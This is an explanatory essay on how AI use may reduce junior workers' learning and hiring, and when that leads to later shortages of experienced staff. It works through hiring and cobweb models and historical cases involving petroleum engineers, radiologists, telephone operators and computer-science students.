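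Gaining expertise while working with AI depends on the learner still doing the thinking that the job will later require. Trying a problem before seeing the answer helps, and so does asking for an explanation. Just accepting the output usually doesn't help, unless the output is what the learner needs to learn.

How much people learn while using AI probably also depends on what they already know. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers AI for drafting. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of their work was either good or poor. Some of them may have learned from the AI while others let it do the work, and their employer could not have told which were which by reading the drafts they wrote with AI.

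Yao looked for the same split over a much longer period, using the practice records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from a pattern of solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts overall, and making fewer quick corrections after a failure. The main comparison is between ordinary users and those who had reached the finals of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

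Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer contest rating points, compared with an average gain of 300. Among the finalists, the relationship was not significant. Among university finalists who started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice moved further towards the pattern were on slightly higher-scoring teams. Yao's explanation is that supervised qualifying rounds eliminate people who let AI do their practice, leaving the AI users who learn from it.

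That explanation is reasonable, but the inference about AI use is a serious weakness. The pattern didn't become more common at any clear point after ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, came out. The change was largest on hard problems, where AI was least able to help. The positive result for university finalists is based on only 67 people, and the lack of a relationship among the finalists as a whole may partly be due to which of them kept practising. The study is valuable mainly because it covers years, while the experiments cover hours or months.

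### How less learning can shrink shared knowledge

An industry can end up knowing less even if every worker makes a sensible choice about how much to learn. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model decisions that require two kinds of knowledge. In accounting, these would be general knowledge, such as how companies tend to hide losses, and knowledge of the particular client. People who work through a case themselves gain both. They benefit from understanding their own case, but what they add to general knowledge mostly helps others.

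AI in this model gives good advice about the particular case. People therefore put less effort into learning, and less new general knowledge reaches everyone else. Existing knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the stock of shared knowledge, E is what people add in a period and D is the uncertainty created by change, the next period's stock is:

X(next) = 1 / (1/(X + E) + D)

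Suppose X is 5 and D is 0.1. If people add 5 each period, the stock stays at 5. If AI leads them to add only 2, the stock falls to 4.1 in the next period and would eventually settle at about 3.6. But people who understand accounting less well get less use out of knowing a client's details, so the reward for learning falls too. If people then add only 1, the stock falls towards 2.7.

Acemoglu and colleagues call the extreme case "knowledge collapse", in which shared knowledge eventually disappears. In their model, this can happen only if the effort people put into learning is extremely sensitive to its reward. When little knowledge is left, a 1% fall in the reward would have to cut effort by more than 4%. The model doesn't show that effort is this sensitive in any real industry. A partial loss of knowledge doesn't require such sensitivity and is the more realistic concern.

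The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that it has already helped scientists design new proteins. When they let AI generate some knowledge without people, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. Better ways of pooling what people learn also help. For example, an accounting firm could circulate a note on every unusual case.

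Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its main results. Older workers could well preserve knowledge for longer by teaching younger ones. But they need someone to teach, so the objection is weaker in an industry that has stopped hiring juniors.

Some early signs of this mechanism have appeared. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on the public website Stack Overflow because they ask AI instead. In the customer-support study, the best agents followed AI's suggestions more and more, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Future versions of the assistant would have fewer original answers to learn from as a result, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in its usefulness during the study.

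### When does losing unaided skill matter?

Losing a skill does little harm if the tool that replaces it is reliable and always available. Few clients, for example, care whether their accountant can add a long column of figures by hand.

If the tool is sometimes unavailable, the overall effect on detection depends on how much it helps when it is available. An analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic's rate rose from 28.4% to 36.5% with AI and fell to 22.4% without it, the clinic would still find adenomas in more patients than before it adopted AI, as long as AI was working in at least 43% of procedures.

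In the Polish clinics, however, the rate with AI was only 25.3%. The difference from the original 28.4% could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit to offset the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerated AI's advantage, because doctors who used it on some days may have performed worse on days without it.

A tool that gives a wrong answer while appearing to work normally is harder to deal with than an outage, which is at least obvious. Yao cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution. Someone has to notice such errors, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in that skill. Yao also cites a study of an accounting firm where reliance on automated software eroded the staff's expertise in work for which they were still accountable.

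Unaided skill matters most where errors are costly and hard to spot, and where AI has few past cases to draw on. It also matters wherever today's juniors will have to judge AI's work or train others. To find out whether they can, a firm has to test them without AI and probably watch them during the test. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after a stricter warning.

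## How long a shortage of experienced staff takes to appear

An industry that trains too few people will run short of experienced staff, however well its trainees learn. But when employers cut junior hiring, the shortage cannot begin until everyone hired before the cut has qualified. Suppose an industry has 1,000 seniors, 6% of whom retire or leave each year, and a junior needs five years to qualify. The industry needs 60 newly qualified people a year to keep 1,000 seniors, so employers hire 60 juniors a year and have 300 in training at any time. In year 0, they halve the intake to 30.

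Juniors who started before the cut keep qualifying for five years, so there are still 1,000 seniors at the start of year 5. From then on, each year's number follows from the last:

seniors next year = 0.94 × seniors this year + newly qualified juniors

This gives 0.94 × 1,000 + 30 = 970 seniors in year 6, then 942, 915, 890 and, in year 10, 867. If employers notice the problem in year 10 and restore the full intake, the first of these new juniors won't qualify until year 15, when only 769 seniors are left.

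| Start of year | Juniors in training | Seniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 150 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 150 | 867 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 300 | 769 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 300 | 831 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 300 | 876 | 0.34 |

Recovery is slow because a normal intake closes only 6% of the remaining gap each year. To get back to 1,000 seniors by year 20, employers would have to take on about 98 juniors a year from year 10 to year 14, almost two-thirds more than normal. They would also have fewer seniors to teach those juniors.

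Cutting junior hiring seems harmless at first because the savings come mostly before the losses. Over ten years, employers take on 300 fewer juniors. Each would have spent five years in training and then, on average, about 17 years as a senior, so the industry saves 1,500 years of junior employment and loses about 5,000 years of senior work. Employers have had 30% of the savings and none of the losses by year 5, and 80% of the savings and about 8% of the losses by year 10.

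Halving the intake is a larger cut than most of the evidence suggests. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* that American vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. If the intake in the example fell by 15% instead of 50%, the industry would have 960 seniors in year 10 and 931 in year 15. Employers might cope by persuading a few people to retire later.

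### Why hiring may swing back and forth

In the example, employers keep the intake at half for ten years whatever happens. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead models firms that choose how many juniors to hire. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks to complete, and a senior completes more of them than a junior. In effect, the firm hires just enough juniors to do the work left over after its seniors have done as much as they can.

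Between one period and the next, a share of the seniors, d_h, leaves. A share of the juniors, d_l, leaves too, and each junior has a probability *q* of learning enough to become a senior. Next period's seniors are therefore those who stay plus the juniors who qualify and stay:

seniors next period = (1 − d_h) × seniors + q(1 − d_l) × juniors

In the long run the number of seniors is steady, so the juniors who move up must exactly replace the seniors who leave. This fixes the junior-to-senior ratio:

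juniors per senior = d_h / [q(1 − d_l)]

In the industry with 1,000 seniors, with a period of one year, d_h is 0.06, no juniors leave, and a fifth of juniors qualify each year. The ratio of juniors to seniors is 0.06 / 0.2, or 0.3, which matches the 300 juniors.

The formula doesn't include productivity, so if AI doubles everyone's output, a firm with a fixed amount of work needs half as many people but the same number of juniors for each senior. Faster learning does change the ratio. If juniors qualified in three years instead of five, it would fall from 0.3 to 0.18. Friebel and colleagues describe this as a permanent change from a pyramid, with more juniors than seniors, towards a diamond, with fewer juniors.

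However, the industry would still have to hire 60 juniors a year to replace the 60 seniors who leave. Faster learning shortens the time people spend as juniors, but it reduces the number who must start only if some would otherwise have dropped out before becoming seniors. The industry can therefore employ fewer juniors at any one time without harm, but a lasting fall in junior hiring is usually harmful unless the industry also needs fewer seniors.

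#### From 43 juniors to one, and back to 40

The route to the long run can be rough. In one of the paper's simulations, firms have 100 tasks. A senior completes 1.4 of them per period and a junior completes 1, until AI raises these numbers to 2.42 and 1.02. In each period 41% of seniors and half of juniors leave, and *q* is 0.79. Working through the equations gives these numbers:

| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
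|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

When AI arrives, the 41 seniors can complete 99 of the 100 tasks, which leaves work for about one junior. By the next period, 17 seniors have left and almost nobody has qualified to replace them. The remaining 24 can do only 59 tasks, so firms hire 40 juniors. Many of those juniors then qualify, so firms again need fewer juniors. Each swing is about a third as large as the one before. The final ratio of juniors to seniors is the same as before AI, although firms employ 30% fewer people.

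Friebel and colleagues call the people who look for a first job in period 1 a "lost cohort". Those who start looking one period later find 40 openings instead of one.

Hiring swings like this if a senior's output divided by a junior's is greater than (1 − d_h) / [q(1 − d_l)]. If the firm has one extra senior today, on average 0.59 of that senior will still be there next period. But the extra senior also does the work of 2.37 juniors, whom the firm no longer hires, and those juniors would have produced 0.94 seniors. The firm therefore has fewer seniors next period, and a surplus turns into a shortage.

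In these simulations, junior numbers swing up and down when a senior does more than about 1.5 times as much work as a junior. If AI raises a junior's output to 1.35 tasks and a senior's to 1.45, the ratio is only 1.07 and the swings disappear. Junior numbers drop from 43 to 30, then climb to 35 and 36. If a senior did more than about four times as much as a junior, the swings would grow until firms alternated forever between hiring no juniors and hiring a large group of them.

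Friebel and colleagues give no calendar length for a period, but it makes most sense as the time a junior needs to qualify. If that is five years, losing 41% of seniors per period means losing about 10% a year, which is high but possible. The hiring freeze would then last five years, but real firms can resume hiring sooner. After one year, when 37 of the 41 seniors remained, there would already be work for about ten juniors. The simulation explains well why a freeze can cause a later shortage, but it probably exaggerates the swings.

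#### When outsiders can't fully replace a firm's own seniors

A firm that runs short of senior staff can hire them from its rivals, but this doesn't reduce the shortage across the industry. Senior staff hired from outside also lack firm-specific skills, so at first they get less done than people who trained at the firm.

Friebel and colleagues add this to the model by making outside seniors less productive for their first period. Firms then promote only from within, and a firm's value rises and falls with the number of seniors it has trained itself. Firms in the model don't keep spare juniors as insurance, because a spare junior's wage costs more today than the future senior is worth. Each firm's value also rises as soon as AI arrives, because the savings on labour outweigh the later disruption, so shareholders would have little reason to object to the freeze.

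### Engineers and the cobweb model

All of this assumes that 40 suitable people apply when firms want 40 juniors, but after several years without openings, students may have chosen other subjects.

*A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) is the classic study of this problem. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains the model using the example of NASA's founding in 1958, which raised demand for engineers immediately, although new ones took four years to train. Students choose a subject based on current pay, so they overreact to a temporary shortage.

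Suppose 100,000 engineers earn $100,000 each. Every extra $10,000 of pay adds 5,000 engineers four years later, and every extra 1,000 engineers lower pay by $1,000. Demand then jumps, and employers bid pay up to $130,000. Four years later there are 115,000 engineers, so pay falls to $115,000 and some students lose interest. After another four years there are 107,500 engineers, and pay rises to $122,500. These swings trace a cobweb on a graph of supply and demand until the market eventually settles at 110,000 engineers earning $120,000.

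Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, doubted that students are this shortsighted. In their model, students estimate what engineers will earn over a whole career and account for how many others are already studying engineering. If students in the example did this perfectly, they would expect pay of $120,000, and the number of engineers would reach 110,000 after four years without overshooting.

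The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes how Ryoo and Rosen tested several kinds of expectations, including the cobweb assumption that students look only at current pay. They concluded that students look ahead, so the supply of engineers should be less volatile than Freeman's model implies. But they also found that enrolment reacts very strongly to career prospects. Current pay is less likely to mislead students who look ahead, but they still leave a field quickly when its future looks poor.

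The dispute continues. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* extended Freeman's model to cover 1948 to 1986, and the model tracked enrolment closely. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, studied American doctoral students in the biomedical sciences, whose training often takes six years or more. When scientists' relative pay was 1% higher, about 3.4% more students enrolled that year, as the cobweb model predicts. But their data cover only twelve years, and enrolment followed government funding even more closely. Each additional funded place brought in about one more student.

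*Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations and Perfect Occupational Mobility* shows that entry into a profession can rise and fall repeatedly even if workers predict wages correctly and can change occupations freely. Whether this happens depends on how firms combine different kinds of workers.

Foresight could make a shortage caused by AI harder to fix. Students who look ahead care how much of today's high pay will remain after they qualify. QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, an online economics lecture, calculates this for a four-year course. If 95% of a pay advantage survives each year, about 67% of its value is left at graduation, after discounting, but if only 20% survives each year, almost nothing is left. Students who expected AI to take over senior work soon would therefore ignore even very high senior salaries, and employers would struggle to bring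 recruitment back up.

American students are already turning away from computing. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information sciences at four-year institutions was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects these figures, reported that graduate enrolment in the field fell by 14% in autumn 2025, while enrolment across all subjects grew by 1%. At the University of Tennessee, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in one year (MarketWatch, 2026).

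Both theories can explain the decline. Students may be reacting to the current weak job market, in which case there could be too few graduates when hiring recovers. Or they may correctly expect fewer jobs in the 2030s. It won't be clear which theory is right until the smaller classes have graduated.

### What if AI replaces the seniors too?

No shortage will appear if the industry's need for seniors falls as fast as the supply. This is a serious objection because a small fall would be enough, about 1.7% a year from year 0 onwards in the 1,000-senior example. If each senior's output grew slightly faster than that, the industry could do the same amount of work despite the halved intake, and the employers would have made a good decision.

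The amount of work may change, though. Suppose AI lets each senior do 20% more work by year 10. If clients want the same amount of accounting, the industry needs 833 seniors and has 867, so there is no shortage. If lower fees lead clients to order 10% more accounting, the industry needs 917 seniors and is 50 short.

Friebel and colleagues get a similar result when they allow new firms to enter the industry. AI lowers costs, new firms open, and if customers buy much more at the lower price, total employment of both juniors and seniors rises. The cycle then starts with a boom in junior hiring, because nobody can train more seniors at short notice. Several years later, these juniors have become seniors, creating a surplus that leads to the hiring freeze.

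The evidence so far doesn't settle whether demand for senior staff will rise or fall. Experienced Americans in occupations exposed to AI have done about as well as others, while German managers more often expect AI to cut senior hiring than to raise it. The lack of a shortage today doesn't show whether one is coming, because American firms began hiring fewer juniors around 2023. In an occupation that takes five years of training, that would not reduce the number of experienced staff until about 2028.

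#### The forecast for 2027

AI may overtake senior staff well before then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to.

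If that happens, cutting the trainee intake in 2027 will not cause a shortage, because the first trainees not hired would have become seniors in 2032, years after AI became able to do the job. Firms might still need people where the law or a client requires a human signature, but probably far fewer than before. The industry would then have to decide what to do with the 1,000 seniors it already has.

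The forecast date could also be too early. Suppose an industry stops taking trainees at the start of 2027 because it expects AI to do its seniors' work by 2032. The table shows how low the number of seniors falls if that AI doesn't arrive and the industry returns to a normal intake after one, two, three or five years.

| Length of the hiring stop | Fewest seniors | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 940 | 2033 |
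| 2 years | 884 | 2034 |
| 3 years | 831 | 2035 |
| 5 years | 734 | 2037 |

A small error in the forecast does little damage. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 65% of the expected pace, AI would reach the level the industry had expected for 2032 in late 2034. Even if employers had taken no trainees in the meantime, they would have been short of senior staff for less than three years, by between 10% and 17% towards the end.

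An error of ten or fifteen years would be much worse, and the industry couldn't repair it quickly. If employers waited until 2032 to see whether the forecast was right, trainees hired that year would qualify in 2037, when more than a quarter of the senior staff would be missing.

Forecasts also change much faster than people can train. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the date by which AI would probably replace a leading lab's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 he gave even odds of AI replacing the best AI researchers before 2029, and by November he thought this would probably happen in 2027. An employer who adjusted its intake after each update would change a five-year training plan several times before the first trainees finished.

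Whether to keep training juniors depends largely on how likely the industry is to need more seniors in the 2030s, when today's trainees would qualify. Suppose training one costs $100,000 more than the junior's work is worth, and a new senior would be worth $400,000 to the industry if it still needed one. Training then pays if the chance of needing that senior is above 25%. Someone who trusts the 2027 forecast may reasonably put the chance lower and stop training, but anyone who sees even a one-in-three chance that AI will leave senior work largely intact should continue. Individual employers would need the chance to be higher than 25%, since they would get only part of the $400,000.

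### Early signs of a shortage

The age structure of the workforce gives the earliest sign of a shortage. In year 5 of the example, the industry still has all 1,000 seniors, but at the usual rate 266 of them will leave within five years, and only 150 juniors are in training to replace them. Anyone who counted both groups could predict the 867 seniors of year 10 almost exactly. In a real industry, seniors in their late fifties should be counted separately from those in their thirties, because an old workforce will lose people faster than its past departures suggest.

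The count of juniors has to cover the whole industry, because a firm with none may be planning to recruit seniors from other firms. It also has to be compared with the number of seniors the industry will need. If AI has reduced that number, 150 juniors may be enough.

The time firms take to fill senior posts shows whether they still need experienced staff. This sign appears later, because vacancies stay open longer only once good candidates are scarce. Employers sometimes take longer for other reasons, such as adding requirements to the job or offering too little money, so it helps to check whether the firm eventually hired someone with the experience it wanted and whether it had to raise its offer.

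Senior pay is the usual test of a shortage, because employers compete for people they can't easily replace. Kuehn and Salzman recount that economists in the 1950s and 1960s found little evidence of an engineer shortage in wages, employment or numbers of graduates. But pay responds late to a shortage, and comparing senior pay with junior pay can mislead. In a version of Friebel and colleagues' model where seniors and juniors depend on each other's work, senior pay relative to junior pay rises and falls with the number of juniors per senior. In the 1,000-senior example, juniors become scarce too, so the ratio of senior to junior pay halves in the first five years and is still low in year 10, when 133 seniors are already missing. Comparing seniors' pay with that of experienced people in other occupations avoids this problem.

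It is hard to tell from recent job advertisements whether experienced staff are becoming scarce. Friebel and colleagues compared American postings in 2021–2022 with those in 2024–2025. In technology firms, postings for juniors fell relative to those for seniors, and the gap between senior and junior salaries narrowed. These firms could have plenty of seniors, or it could be too soon for a shortage to affect pay. In accounting, the mix of junior and senior postings changed little, but senior salaries rose relative to junior ones. Seniors there may be getting scarce, or AI may have made each of them more productive.

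Official statistics will probably confirm a shortage late. The National Academies point out that data on scientists and engineers tend to reveal a turning point only years after it has happened. If a fall in the number of senior staff takes two years to appear in the data, and training takes five, the first people hired in response will qualify seven years after the shortage began. An industry that keeps its own yearly count of trainees and expected retirements could start hiring before the shortage begins.

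## What earlier hiring cuts and forecasts led to

According to the delay model, an industry can cut its trainee intake for years before it runs short of experienced staff, and it avoids a shortage if it stops needing them. Both outcomes have happened. The table lists four American cases, including one in which a famous forecast called for a cut that never happened.

| Occupation | Shock | What happened to the intake | What followed |
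|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum engineers | Oil-price crash, 1986 | Student numbers fell by 87% between 1983 and 1990 | Shortage by 1997, surplus by 2016, few graduates again by 2023 |
| Radiologists | Forecast in 2016 that AI would soon replace them | Training places increased | Shortage, with other causes |
| Telephone operators | Mechanical switching, 1920–1940 | Most of the jobs disappeared | No lasting shortage, but existing operators lost out |
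| Software developers | Dot-com crash, 2000; fewer junior jobs from 2023 | Student numbers fell both times | Recovery after the crash; too early to tell for the current fall |

### Petroleum engineers after the oil-price crash

High oil prices in the late 1970s led American companies to hire large numbers of engineers. The companies began cutting exploration in 1982, and cut much more after the price crashed in 1986. Employment in exploration and production fell from a peak of 754,500 in 1982 to 321,000 by June 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This Well's Nearly Run Dry*.

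Undergraduate enrolment in petroleum engineering dropped from 11,014 in 1983 to 1,387 in 1990 and stayed below 2,000 until 2005, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Students Lose Enthusiasm for Petroleum Degrees*. The Kansas Geological Survey (1997) traces the decline to the first cuts in exploration and says the oil price crash accelerated it.

By 1997, eleven years after the crash, employers were complaining of a shortage. That delay roughly matches the training time. Someone who decided against the subject in 1986 would otherwise have graduated in 1990. According to the National Petroleum Council's *Human Resources* (2007), recruits then needed three or four years to work independently at companies that gave them difficult decisions early, and nine to twelve at more cautious ones. That person would therefore have started working independently between 1993 and 2002. But oil companies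 also had far fewer jobs to fill after the layoffs, and the shortage became noticeable only as new techniques revived exploration in places such as the Gulf of Mexico.

Pay showed little sign of a shortage. Companies offered new graduates $45,000 a year in 1997, 15% more than in 1991, but consumer prices had risen slightly faster. Enrolment was still falling, though recruiters were competing for graduates. One industry official said that the sons and daughters of petroleum engineers no longer went into the business. If students had looked only at the current job market, as the cobweb model assumes, enrolment should have started to recover.

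Many laid-off petroleum engineers didn't return when the industry recovered because they had found other careers, according to Hart Energy, an industry publisher. The number of American petroleum engineers fell from 33,000 in 1983 to 18,000 in 2002.

#### The missing age group

Twenty years after the crash, the largest age group in the North American industry was 45 to 49, people who had joined around 1980. There were too few engineers in their thirties to succeed them. Companies recruited experienced engineers from each other, which the National Petroleum Council called a "negative-sum game" because the company that lost an engineer had to pay a search fee or train two beginners.

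Foreign graduates helped only briefly. In 2005 Indonesia, Venezuela and China were training more petroleum specialists than they needed, but within a year companies were hiring so fast that even those countries could not meet demand.

It is hard to say how severe the shortage became. In a 2005 survey, the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, predicted that by 2009 the industry would lack 38% of the engineers and geoscientists it needed. The Institute wanted to attract students, so its forecast is better evidence of employers' worry than of the size of the shortage.

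#### From shortage to surplus and back

Higher prices and the shale boom brought the students back. Enrolment reached 11,474 in autumn 2014, according to JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Then the oil price fell from about $100 a barrel to about $45. Enrolment hardly changed for a year, but by 2017 it had dropped to 6,263.

That was too late for students who had enrolled during the boom. A record 2,550 of them graduated in 2017, JPT reports. In autumn 2015, about half of Texas Tech University's class of 2016 seemed likely to get job offers, but by December the estimate had fallen below a quarter, according to JPT's *Petroleum Engineering Graduation Rate Exceeds Demand*. This looks like the cobweb model, but the students weren't necessarily shortsighted, since they could hardly have predicted the oil price four years ahead.

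The surplus didn't last. JPT's *More Students Going Into Petroleum Engineering Programs* reports that in late 2023 only 660 students were due to graduate, and most already had jobs. The many graduates of the 2010s might have filled the gap, but a large number had left the industry. In *History Matching of Petroleum Engineering Graduation Rates*, Rassenfoss quotes a former president of the society who thought that perhaps half had moved to other careers.

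In JPT's *From Classroom to Oil Patch*, the head of a petroleum engineering department expects about 600 graduates a year for roughly 1,200 openings. Companies fill some of those openings by hiring other engineers and teaching them about oil, so the shortage can be smaller than the gap between graduates and openings.

#### What carries over to AI

The fall in oil prices reduced demand for both experienced engineers and beginners, and a later rise in prices restored it. Advances in AI are unlikely to reverse as the fall in oil prices did. Demand for any senior staff AI replaces will probably return only if customers buy much more of the service.

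If AI replaces only beginners, a shortage of senior workers could appear sooner than it did in oil. The industry adopting AI would still need all its senior workers, whereas the oil companies had cut many of the jobs they would otherwise have struggled to fill.

The supply of new engineers is a better guide. Students stayed away for years after employers wanted them back, former staff didn't return, and hiring from rivals didn't increase the total number of engineers. These problems didn't depend on why companies had stopped hiring.

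### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, because AI would do the job better within five years. A decade later, American hospitals are short of radiologists. Marit Health claims in a company blog that the prediction caused the shortage because medical students believed Hinton and stopped applying.

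Shi (2015), in *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor*, reported 1,141 applicants for 999 training places in 2015, the fewest applicants in 15 years and a year before Hinton spoke. A weak job market is a more likely reason for the low number than his forecast. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, described an earlier campaign to cut training places because jobs were scarce, and noted the concern that such cuts could lead to a shortage later.

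Radiology became harder to get into after Hinton's remark. *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, shows that competition for training places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018. The number of places also grew, from 1,099 in 2018 to 1,230 in 2025, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors.

The forecast may still have discouraged some people from choosing radiology. In a survey of 401 Canadian medical students and trainee doctors, described by RT Medical, 2.5% said AI had been extremely influential in their view of radiology as a career and 57% reported a slight or moderate effect. But once programmes were filling nearly all their places, more applicants would not have produced many more radiologists. That would have required more places, which need more funding, according to a programme director interviewed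 by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

Interest has fallen again recently, with 15.5% fewer applicants in 2026 than in 2023, according to APDR. AI could be one reason, since it improved greatly in those three years, but the figures don't show why people chose other specialties. So far the decline hasn't reduced the intake. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that programmes offered 31 more places in 2026 than in 2025 and filled 97.6% of all places, down from 98.4%, which works out at about 20 more trainees.

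#### Why AI tools did not empty the reading room

Radiology seemed easy to automate because the images are digital and an answer is often clearly right or wrong. The 2025 Works in Progress essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counts more than 700 radiology models that American regulators had cleared. But most were built to detect one condition in one type of image, and some performed up to 20 percentage points worse at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data. Many malpractice insurers refused to cover a diagnosis unless a doctor had reviewed it.

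Detection software can create more work. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted an early form of it performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that current detection tools can also slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which warnings are false.

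Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that it took up 36% of their time. A reader of the essay objected that the remaining time included meals, teaching and image-guided operations, so the share is probably much higher for a radiologist who mainly reads scans.

A tool that saves radiologists time may not reduce the number a hospital needs, because demand for imaging can grow faster than productivity. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American patient rose by 60%. Reading 60% more images would take radiologists 26% more time with the X-ray productivity gain, but 19% less with the CT gain. This estimate is rough because it combines data from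 one Canadian hospital with national American figures.

#### Pay and vacancies in 2025 and 2026

Vacancy rates for radiologists were at a record high in 2025, according to Works in Progress. The essay puts their average income at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the real increase was about 9%. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives a higher 2025 average of $571,000.

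An ageing population explains the shortage better than Hinton's forecast does. Issue Number One (2026) reports that older Americans use medical imaging at least twice as much as everyone else, and that doctors' fear of lawsuits also increases the number of scans. It also reports that AI is not yet reducing radiologists' workload.

Some of the evidence people cite about Hinton's forecast concerns a different occupation. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than expected for its size. Technologists take scans, but Hinton's forecast was about reading them, so this shortage is weak evidence about whether he was right.

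If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists, the shortage would probably have been serious. Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so the shortage would have begun in the early 2020s, when demand was growing. At roughly 1,100 training places a year, a five-year stop would have left the country with about 5,500 fewer radiologists.

Radiologists who start training now may still not all be needed for a whole career. Most of the tools in these studies did one narrow task, and AI has become far more general since. Hinton was wrong about the five years, but someone who starts training in 2026 will qualify in about 2031 and may hope to work until the 2060s.

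### Telephone operators

Early telephone companies employed operators, mostly young women, to connect calls by hand. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened when AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed mechanical switches. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T automated over half the network, and most of the operators' jobs disappeared.

AT&T automated its service in different cities at different times, so the two economists could compare young women's employment in cities that had switched with employment in those that hadn't. Automation did not reduce the overall employment of later generations of young women. Growth in office jobs and lower-skilled service jobs, some of them new kinds of work, made up for the lost operator jobs.

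The women already working as operators did worse. Many women changed their surname when they married, which makes them hard to trace from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to link them. Ten years later, former operators in the automated cities were more likely to have a lower-paying occupation or no job, a loss that total employment figures don't show.

The telephone industry had no lasting shortage of experienced operators because automatic switches did their work as well as the beginners' work. Hiring fewer beginners in 1930 therefore didn't leave AT&T short of experienced operators in 1940.

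AT&T also had a long time to adjust. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but the company began replacing operators only in the late 1910s and took decades more to finish (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). The change was slow, like factory electrification, and AT&T could keep hiring operators in cities that still needed them while it automated others.

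Later generations' recovery may be harder to repeat with AI. Many young women who would once have become operators found clerical jobs instead, and those jobs are now among the most exposed to AI. Service jobs are a likelier alternative this time, and young Americans' employment has been growing in less exposed occupations.

### Computer-science students

An industry's future workforce can shrink when fewer students choose the field, even if employers make no decision about training. Computer-science enrolment fell after the dot-com crash of 2000, when many internet companies failed. It later recovered, and Fortune describes how technology companies' demand for programmers drew in large numbers of students in the decade or so before the current decline.

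Computer-science enrolment is now falling again. At the University of California, it fell by 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, its first decline since the dot-com crash, according to Loizos's *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)* (2026). Nationally, enrolment fell in autumn 2025 at every type of institution and every level of degree that the National Student Clearinghouse tracks. At four-year universities, it fell more steeply than in any other field, according to Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*.

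American firms began hiring fewer junior developers around 2023, and computing enrolment at the University of California began to fall in 2024. The timing was similar in petroleum engineering, where students took about two years to react to the 2014 fall in oil prices. Predictions about AI may also have put students off computing.

Some students may have changed courses without leaving the field. San Diego, which had just introduced a degree in AI, was the only University of California campus where computer-science enrolment didn't fall. If other universities record such degrees separately, the published figures overstate the loss of future programmers.

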